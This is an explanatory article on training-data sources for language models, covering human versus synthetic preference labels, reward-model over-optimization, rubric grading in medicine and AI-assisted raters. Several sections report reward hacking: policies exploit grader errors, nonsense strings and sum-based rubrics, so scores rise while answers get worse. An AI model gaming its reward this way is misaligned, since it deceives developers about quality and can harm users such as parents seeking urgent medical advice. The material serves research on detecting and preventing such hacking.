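Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget, from $100 to $1,000. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results stopped improving or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. All the synthetic examples came from one writer and one judge, so additional examples probably contained less and less new information.

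The best human data for helpfulness improved the models slowly but kept improving them. At 10,000 examples, which cost $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data, and small amounts made results worse. Qwen won 41% of its comparisons before training and 20% after training on 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 examples to recover.

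Mixtures of human and synthetic data nearly always did worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. The researchers spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human examples and the rest on synthetic ones. On summaries, for example, Llama's win rate was 52% to 56% with the mixtures, 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. An even mixture is hard to achieve because synthetic data is so much cheaper. Even when 90% of the budget goes to human data, it buys about 14 synthetic helpfulness examples for each human one. The experiment didn't test cleverer ways to divide the work, such as sending people only the pairs that the AI judge is unsure about.

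An AI model with 20 billion parameters judged which responses won. It agreed with two of the researchers 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. But it may favor some of the same qualities as the AI judge that labelled the synthetic data, which would make that data look better than people would find it. The trained models were also all small. Stronger models for writing and judging the synthetic data might raise the level at which it stops helping.

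The researchers estimated the $1.30 price from Anthropic's reported spending on crowdworkers for another dataset, and their conclusions held for prices from $1.00 to $1.60. Skilled raters cost far more. In the earlier example of a $500,000 contract, each seven-minute comparison by a rater paid $50 an hour cost nearly $9, so 10,000 comparisons would cost about $88,000. But the price of synthetic data leaves out the cost of the human judgments that helped train the AI judge.

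The quality of the human data varied widely too. Training on HelpSteer3, whose raters followed written guidelines, steadily made the models more helpful. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores left all three models worse than before. Reddit users also vote for jokes and for comments they see first, so a developer shouldn't assume that labels are good just because people produced them.

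### Why a reward model fails under pressure

A reward model imitates the labels it is trained on imperfectly, whether they come from humans or an AI. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores too highly by mistake.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human raters, because human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much. They treated this model's scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, trained policies against those smaller models, and then checked the policies' true scores. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true scores rose for a while and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimization, a form of reward hacking.

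It also occurs in best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers, the reward model picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The reward model's score for that answer was almost four times as high, but its true score was below the starting model's average. With 30,000 answers, the choice was good again. Results for single questions are erratic, but the trend is much smoother when averaged over many questions.

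Chance errors cause part of the shortfall. An output can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and selecting the highest scores picks outputs of both kinds. Suppose true quality and the errors both follow bell curves of the same width. Outputs that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1 point above it in true quality. Higher-scoring outputs are still better on average, so these errors slow progress but don't reverse it.

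Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, raters might compare answers of 50 to 200 words and usually prefer the longer one because it is more complete. The reward model may then learn to score longer answers higher. This works until the policy starts producing 1,000-word answers, which are far longer than any the raters compared. If the reward model scores these answers highly, training makes them more common, whether or not raters would prefer them.

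Gao and colleagues found formulas that describe the whole rise and fall. Let $d$ be the distance between the trained policy and the starting model, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the drift penalty. The true reward $R$, measured from the starting model's average, is then approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

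The number $\alpha$ reflects how much true reward the policy gains as it moves away from the starting model, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the reward model's faults reduce that gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The table below uses made-up values for reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

| Distance $d$ | Divergence $d^2$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
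| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The true reward peaks at a distance of about 4.5. At 12.2 the policy is no better than the starting model, and beyond that it is worse, even though the reward model's scores rise throughout. For a 200-token answer, the divergence of 20 at the peak means that the tokens the policy writes are, on average, about 10% more probable under the policy than under the starting model.

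In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak to a distance of 10.3 and raises the true reward at the peak from 1.79 to 3.09. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training.

Best-of-n sampling moves a much shorter distance. Choosing among 10 answers gives a distance of about 1.2, and choosing among 60,000 gives only about 3.2. The researchers chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

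In these tests, the drift penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would. It didn't solve over-optimization, because the true reward at any given distance from the starting model was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Later work found the same problem in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

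A developer who tracks only the win rate can think that training is going well when the model is becoming less accurate. When Oh and colleagues used a weak AI judge, their policies often won more than 90% of comparisons with the starting model while losing more than 10 points of accuracy on standard tests.

In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the divergence a developer should allow during training grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3.

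All these experiments used a model's judgments as the standard of quality. They measure how far the policy drifts from those judgments. Any difference between what raters choose and what people really want is an additional source of error that they don't measure.

### Fresh labels as the policy changes

The remedy is on-policy data, as it was for the endless rallies on Pong. Once the policy writes 1,000-word answers, raters can compare them with shorter ones and choose the shorter ones when those are better. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert notes that the need for such data is poorly documented, although many developers rely on it.

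Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward increases by

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.4$, splitting a distance of 8 into four rounds would raise the true reward from 1.35 to about 5.8. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every new reward model is as good in its round as the first was, and that the distances covered in separate rounds add up. Fresh data also does not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from chance errors.

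*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small policy. In each round, a larger reward model labelled new outputs for 1,000 instructions. After the first round, pushing the policy past a divergence of about 200 made it worse than the starting model. By the fourth round, the policy was still better than the starting model at that distance. However, some over-optimization remained, and most methods improved little after the third round.

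Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but this also gave it four times as much data. The version trained on only the newest comparisons is a fairer test of fresh labels, since the amount of data stayed the same. It also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so newer labels helped, not just more labels.

When each round in the experiment continued from the previous policy, a policy that had over-optimized usually failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the original model each time was safer but threw away some useful training. The policy and reward models that Wolf and colleagues trained each had well under a billion parameters, so the number of worthwhile rounds could be different for a large chatbot.

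*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier chatbot, describes repeated rounds of human rating, with more than a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Later batches were usually larger because Meta hired more raters and they became faster with practice. As the model improved, raters more often found its two answers about equally good. The share of pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell.

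Fresh comparisons are therefore most useful when they cover the current policy's outputs, but they become harder to make as training proceeds. Slight preferences also seem less stable than strong ones. If that pattern held for Llama 2's raters, Meta learned less per comparison from the later batches than from the earlier ones.

AI feedback makes frequent rounds of labelling much easier. A developer can have an AI judge label a new policy's outputs the same day, while human labelling may have to be booked weeks ahead. But frequent relabelling by the same AI judge will repeat that judge's faults.

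### What people still have to label

A developer who uses an AI judge needs to know how often it is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore calls for a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled as well. Suppose the sample shows that the judge accepts 95% of good answers but also 40% of bad ones. If the judge then accepts 78% of a new model's answers, the true share of good answers, $t$, satisfies

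$$0.95\,t + 0.40\,(1-t) = 0.78$$

which gives 69%. The judge's raw figure is 9 points too high.

The correction's accuracy depends on how large and how recent the sample is. If people had labelled only 50 bad answers, the judge's true acceptance rate for bad answers could lie between 26% and 54%, and the corrected share between 59% and 75%. With 500 bad answers, the corrected share would lie between about 66% and 71%. The sample also becomes outdated after a policy trains against the judge, because the policy's bad answers may then be just the kind that the judge accepts. The 40% figure no longer applies, and people have to label a new sample.

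Human labels also show an AI judge where one grade ends and the next begins. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested programs that grade how relevant search results are. Sixteen human labels for each topic raised agreement with human assessors by 0.096 to 0.166 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of the improvement came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labelling the three results that a search engine had ranked highest changed agreement by 0.031 at most. The written guidelines had probably left the boundaries between grades unclear, and a few well-chosen examples clarified them.

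How many labels people must supply depends on the precision a developer wants and on how closely the AI judge's ratings match theirs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating this number. It treats AI ratings as a possible substitute for human ones when the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined. For judgments about safety or mental health, it keeps expert ratings as the standard for checking the AI.

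Lambert reports that, apart from comparisons, developers now use people mainly to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Prompts determine which subjects a model trains on, so the people who write them influence the result even if they never see an output. On the hardest tasks, an AI judge may be no better at spotting a mistake than the model that made it.

An AI judge also can't replace people whom a developer consults as an authority, in Coyne's sense. It might accurately predict how a representative panel would vote on a political question, but the panel's members would not have made the decision.

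## Having experts write criteria for an AI grader

An expert can write a rubric that lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, and an AI grader then checks each answer against it. An hour of a doctor's work can then help score thousands of answers, whereas comparing outputs takes more of the expert's time for every pair. Developers use rubrics mainly in fields such as medicine, where no program can check an answer and few people are qualified to judge it.

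### Turning a checklist into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how this works in training. The policy writes several answers to a prompt (16 in their experiments), the grader decides which criteria each answer meets, and a program adds up the points to give the reward. If criterion $i$ is worth $w_i$ points, and $s_i$ is 1 when the criterion holds for an answer and 0 when it doesn't, a common formula for the score is

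$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The denominator includes only the points for positive criteria, so it is the highest total an answer can reach. Negative criteria describe faults, and an answer loses points for each fault it contains.

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. The points in this rubric are made up for illustration.

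| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care immediately | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | +4 | No | Yes |
| Gives advice on feeding and fluids | +3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature accurately | +3 | No | Yes |
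| Suggests fever medicine without asking a doctor first | −8 | No | Yes |
| Total out of 25 | | 15 (60%) | 7 (28%) |

Answer A advises the family, in two sentences, to go to hospital. Answer B is long and well organised, but it recommends medicine and watching the baby at home overnight. The rubric correctly ranks A higher, but only because B recommends medicine. If the policy learns to leave out the medicine, B rises to 60% and ties with A, even though it still recommends staying at home with a baby who may be seriously ill. If the policy also adds "see a doctor if the fever lasts", a careless grader might award the first ten points, and B would score 100%.

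The doctor could fix this by adding a criterion that deducts ten points for advising the parent to wait. But the doctor would have to anticipate the bad advice, whereas a rater comparing A with B would only have to notice it.

### How well AI graders agree with doctors

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known test built on expert rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026).

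OpenAI also had physicians apply 34 of the more general criteria, to compare their verdicts with those of its grader, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as between physicians. The grader's macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 averages two accuracy scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met", so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always said "met" would be right that often, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

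Newer graders get similar results. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the same verdicts, while individual physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues, so by this measure an AI grader is about as good as a second doctor.

That offers only limited reassurance about using the grader in training. A policy would struggle to find an answer that fools every doctor, because doctors differ from one another, but a single grader can repeat the same mistake on every output. The choice of grader also changes the results. Gemma-4-31B scored one model's answers 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions. Results on the 34 general criteria are also weak evidence about the tens of thousands of criteria that each apply to only one conversation.

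The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases they judged. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording, but were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Experts who write a rubric can therefore prevent some disputes by making the case more specific, although missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

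Models still fall well short of full marks on the harder versions of HealthBench. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives these scores for answers written without extended reasoning, so the models could probably do better:

| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.2 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 57.8 |

The scores include a correction for length. Each 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 lowers the score by 7.8 points on HealthBench Hard and by 2.9 points on HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations with clinicians. Without this correction, a model could raise its score by writing longer responses that happen to meet more criteria.

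### Comparing professional work

Some work is hard to reduce to a checklist. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), another OpenAI test, covers tasks such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations, drawn from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and each comparison takes more than an hour. With nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, testing one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time.

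The team therefore trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. A tie counted as half agreement with a win or a loss. The grader agreed with experts less often on the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to other evidence that models often favour their own output. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader is thus least reliable for the comparisons that a developer of a strong model most needs, and OpenAI still recommends human experts.

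In the original results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. A model with a 10-point Elo lead wins about 51% of the time, so the top three are nearly tied. These ratings compare models with one another and don't measure how often they beat a professional.

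A grader built for testing can easily be used in training. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who co-leads one of OpenAI's post-training teams, says that most of its evaluation methods would work almost unchanged in training. He also says that fewer and fewer people can judge the models accurately in specialised fields.

### What training on rubrics gains

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. They compared several sources of supervision:

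| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI grader gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric versions, the grader read the criteria and then gave one overall mark, which had worked better than adding up points. Rubrics beat plain AI scoring by a wide margin, but much of the advantage disappeared once the plain grader had a reference answer too. The test may also favour rubrics, since it uses criteria of the same kind. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without this problem, rubrics improved on plain scoring by at most 7% in relative terms. The researchers did not train a model on human comparisons, so the experiment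 doesn't show whether rubrics are better than ordinary RLHF.

The physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones did about equally well. Expert knowledge still mattered, because the model wrote worse rubrics when it had no reference answer. So a doctor who writes one good answer may contribute almost as much as one who writes a list of criteria.

Without guidance, models tend to write rubrics that reward completeness. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by a model with no examples to follow resembled experts' rubrics only weakly to moderately. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model wrote checklists for grading sections of research papers, and these scored AI-written text above the experts' own. The checklists gave credit for summarizing the whole paper in every section. An automatic procedure then revised the instructions for writing rubrics, using expert texts as the standard,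 and by the fourth round the experts' writing scored higher.

Experts can also edit criteria that a model has drafted. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) used this method to adapt 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine in *JHealthBench-L*. Specialists accepted the model's version of 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians then reviewed the criteria without knowing who had written them, and approved 93.6% without changes. Editing saves much of the work, but experts who start from a draft may not notice what it leaves out.

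Once a rubric exists, applying it costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run with an average of 7.4 expert-edited criteria per prompt. Its settings imply about 12,800 graded answers, or about 95,000 verdicts on individual criteria, for $12. The average score rose only from 0.756 to 0.795, and the researchers picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same prompts they used to measure the gain.

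A grader also applies the same criteria to every answer, though not with perfect consistency. Hisada and colleagues found that 7.3% of verdicts on criteria they had modified changed when the same answers were graded again. Developers can also see which criteria an answer met, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons gives only a single number. If a policy starts adding needless disclaimers, developers can look for the criterion that rewards disclaimers.

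### Higher scores, worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this training can go wrong. The grader can misapply a good criterion, or the rubric can leave out something important. To find grading errors, they had three stronger AI models from different companies regrade the answers during training. They then counted the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met but all three models marked as unmet.

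The rejected share on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate grader. The policy's apparent progress under the weaker grader was therefore increasingly false, and the better grader reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

The errors fell into three groups of similar size. Graders accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited the answer with a claim it never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A grader makes the third mistake when, for example, it accepts "see a doctor if the fever lasts" as advice to get care immediately. The stronger of the two graders made fewer errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

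A better grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger grader, AI judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same three model families preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

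Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics usually reward. In the model-written rubrics they used, 90.2% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, compared with 76.1% in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. An expert can list what an answer should include more easily than all the ways it might mislead or bore the reader.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern but explains it differently. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physicians' criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

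The researchers blame the scoring method, which adds up points and so lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy extras, as Answer B did. Before training the model, they tested this by editing its answers. Naming one more concrete item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy is to group criteria that belong together and award a group's points only if the answer satisfies all of them. In the fever example, one group could contain the first two criteria and the warning against medicine, worth 23 points in total, and another could contain the criteria worth the remaining ten points. Answer A would then score 23 out of 33, or 70%, and Answer B without the medicine would score 30%. Both scored 60% under the ordinary sum.

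The full method also adds to each group a description of a failure that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the main decision from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria with their wording unchanged recovered about a third of the loss. Adding up points therefore seems to be part of the problem, but the missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise could still explain much of the loss.

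Both studies relied on AI judges for their main results, so the harm to real patients could be larger or smaller than these scores suggest. The policies were also trained on rubrics written by models. Physicians' rubrics might hold up better because they devote more points to faults, but HealthBench's are still mostly lists of things to include.

Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list.

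### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

Developers want to find a grader's weaknesses before a policy exploits them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a grader and observe when a policy begins to exploit them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which of a grader's existing flaws a policy will exploit first.

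They studied AI judges that compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Some of these judges accept nonsense, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". A policy can learn such a trick only if it happens to produce it and the judge then rewards it. The researchers therefore multiply the two rates to get what they call the trick's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

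Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is how often the untrained policy produces the trick, and $f$ is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times per step. A trick produced 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The policy should discover the first trick sooner, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

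The team ran 36 main training runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited a loophole in 12 of them. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In only six was that also the trick the judge accepted most often. The team designed six further runs so that the trick with the highest exposure was not the one accepted most often, and the policy again exploited the highest-exposure trick first every time.

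A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge also accepted the nonsense strings more often.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method rewards an answer according to how much better it scores than other answers to the same problem, so a successful trick gets a larger reward when most honest attempts fail. In these runs, such a trick had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. This is a concern for expert rubrics because developers use them on difficult questions.

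The prediction has been tested only under narrow conditions. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and almost never produced the tricks by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first trained it on examples of them. They also knew which 14 kinds of trick to look for. Rubric graders make subtler mistakes, such as accepting an answer that meets only half of a criterion, and an untrained policy probably writes half-complete answers very often. If the formula holds for those mistakes, their exposure would be high from the start, and a policy would begin to exploit them early.

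### How experts can check the grader

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a spot-check in which researchers drew three cases at random for each of 53 conditions, 159 in all. Three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics judged whether a model's answers met each criterion, without seeing one another's verdicts or the grader's. The researchers scored each physician against a reference label from the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two.

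The grader passed if its macro F1 was at least as high as the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% margin of error included the physicians' average. The second condition is too lenient for a small sample, because fewer cases widen the margin and make passing easier. Developers could instead require the whole margin to lie above a minimum they set beforehand. They shouldn't set that minimum near perfect agreement, because the physicians in Hisada and colleagues' project agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51.

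The 159 answers all came from one model. A grader used in training also needs to be checked on the current policy's answers, since training may have made some initially rare mistakes more common. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* compares the training grader with a stronger grader from another model family and records how often the training grader marks a criterion as met when the stronger one does not. Experts could focus on those disagreements and also check a random sample of the other verdicts, in case both graders are wrong.

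The random sample can be small. Suppose experts check 100 newly credited criteria early in training and reject 39, then check another 100 later and reject 65. Mahmoud and colleagues found these rejection rates for their weak grader. A difference this large would very rarely occur by chance, so the developer could safely conclude that the policy was exploiting the grader.

Checking the grader's verdicts can't reveal a criterion that nobody wrote. To find one, experts have to set the rubric aside and compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. If they preferred the starting model's answers in 39 of 50 pairs, or 78%, the 95% confidence interval would be 65% to 87%, which is clear evidence that the rubric is missing something. Their reasons for those preferences could then become new criteria.

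## Giving raters AI help

An expert checking an AI grader can miss the same mistake as the grader, and so can a rater comparing two long answers. Developers therefore look for ways to give people AI help while they judge. The person still makes at least some of the decisions, whereas in AI feedback a model makes them. The aim is for the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone, which is possible only if they make different mistakes and the better judgment usually prevails when they disagree.

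### Four kinds of help

Suppose a chatbot writes that the Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure until 1931. This is false because the taller Chrysler Building opened in 1930. A rater who remembers that the Empire State Building opened in 1931 could easily accept the claim.

| Design | What the rater gets |
|---|---|
| Critique | A note that the date is wrong because the Chrysler Building was already taller |
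| Evidence | Quotes from web pages about the heights and dates of tall buildings, with no verdict |
| Arguments for both sides | A case for 1931 based on the Empire State Building, and a case against it based on the Chrysler Building |
| Division by confidence | The sentence to judge, but only if the AI is unsure about it |

A critique saves raters a lot of work, since confirming a mistake is usually easier than finding one. But it also gives them a conclusion, which may be wrong, whereas evidence lets them reach their own. Researchers who show raters arguments for both sides hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. If two AI models also reply to each other's arguments, the method is called debate. Dividing items by confidence changes which ones people judge, and developers can combine this with any of the other designs.

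The main danger is over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's wrong advice where one would have judged better alone.

### Early results

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. The same year, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic let people question a chatbot while they answered difficult exam and reading questions. People with the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone.

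Debate had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the earlier studies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a text that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges who could not see the text. But when Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

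OpenAI applied critiques to computer code in 2024. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming tasks, and OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out such flaws. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In his 2024 talk, Leike described a test in which raters had to judge, without running the programs, whether they worked. The raters were more accurate on average with critiques, but the difference could have been chance, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

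### Sending the uncertain items to people

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gives the clearest example of people and AI doing better together. Raters and an AI fact-checker judged the accuracy of the same 1,918 chatbot sentences. The AI split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

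The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of the 33 remaining runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 0.61.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while the raters' majority was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority. The researchers therefore used the raters' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's on all the others. The accuracy of such a combination is

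$$a + s\,(h - m)$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy on all items, $s$ is the share of items that go to people, and $h$ and $m$ are the accuracy of people and of the AI on that share. The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, so

$$87.7 + 0.146 \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 89.3$$

In a later run, raters also saw the quotes and search results that the AI had found, and their majority was right about 84.5% of the 280 sentences. The same formula gives

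$$87.7 + 0.146 \times (84.5 - 60.5) \approx 91.2$$

The published figure is 91.3%, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. Counted in sentences, people without help corrected about 30 more of the AI's mistakes than they introduced, and people with evidence corrected about 67 more than they introduced.

Dividing the items also saves a lot of work. Collecting five ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 95 hours at the pace of the evidence run, while doing so for all 1,918 would take about 380 hours, even at the faster pace of the raters who worked without help.

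The gains will probably be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 for how well it worked on these same sentences and did not test it on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on that exact number.

The other reason is that practice may explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The evidence run was open to people who had taken part before, and the researchers compared it with the first run, when raters were new to the task. Individual raters in the evidence run judged 75.1% of the 280 sentences correctly. In a later run, practised raters without help judged 74.1% correctly.

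### Showing quotes or showing a verdict

Jain and colleagues ran a fairer test of evidence in an earlier experiment, dividing raters into ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | All sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
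|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate from the group's overall accuracy and the AI's. The other figures come directly from the study.

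Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when it was right but worse than chance when it was wrong, even though they had read several warnings that it could be mistaken. The warnings may have helped little because raters still had to work out when the AI was wrong. Some raters were offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for being right at least 80% of the time, but they relied on wrong verdicts as much as the others.

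The quotes were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI sometimes found useful pages but drew the wrong conclusion from them, and that a rater who saw only the quotes could still draw the right one.

The two opposite outputs, which resembled a one-round debate, prevented over-reliance but did not help raters. The researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. Many raters may also have stopped reading, because the text was twice as long as the next longest form of help.

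These figures also suggest when a developer should skip the raters. Suppose people reacted to verdicts in the same way however accurate the AI was. If it were right 90% of the time, raters who saw its verdicts would be right

$$0.9 \times 86\% + 0.1 \times 45\% \approx 82\%$$

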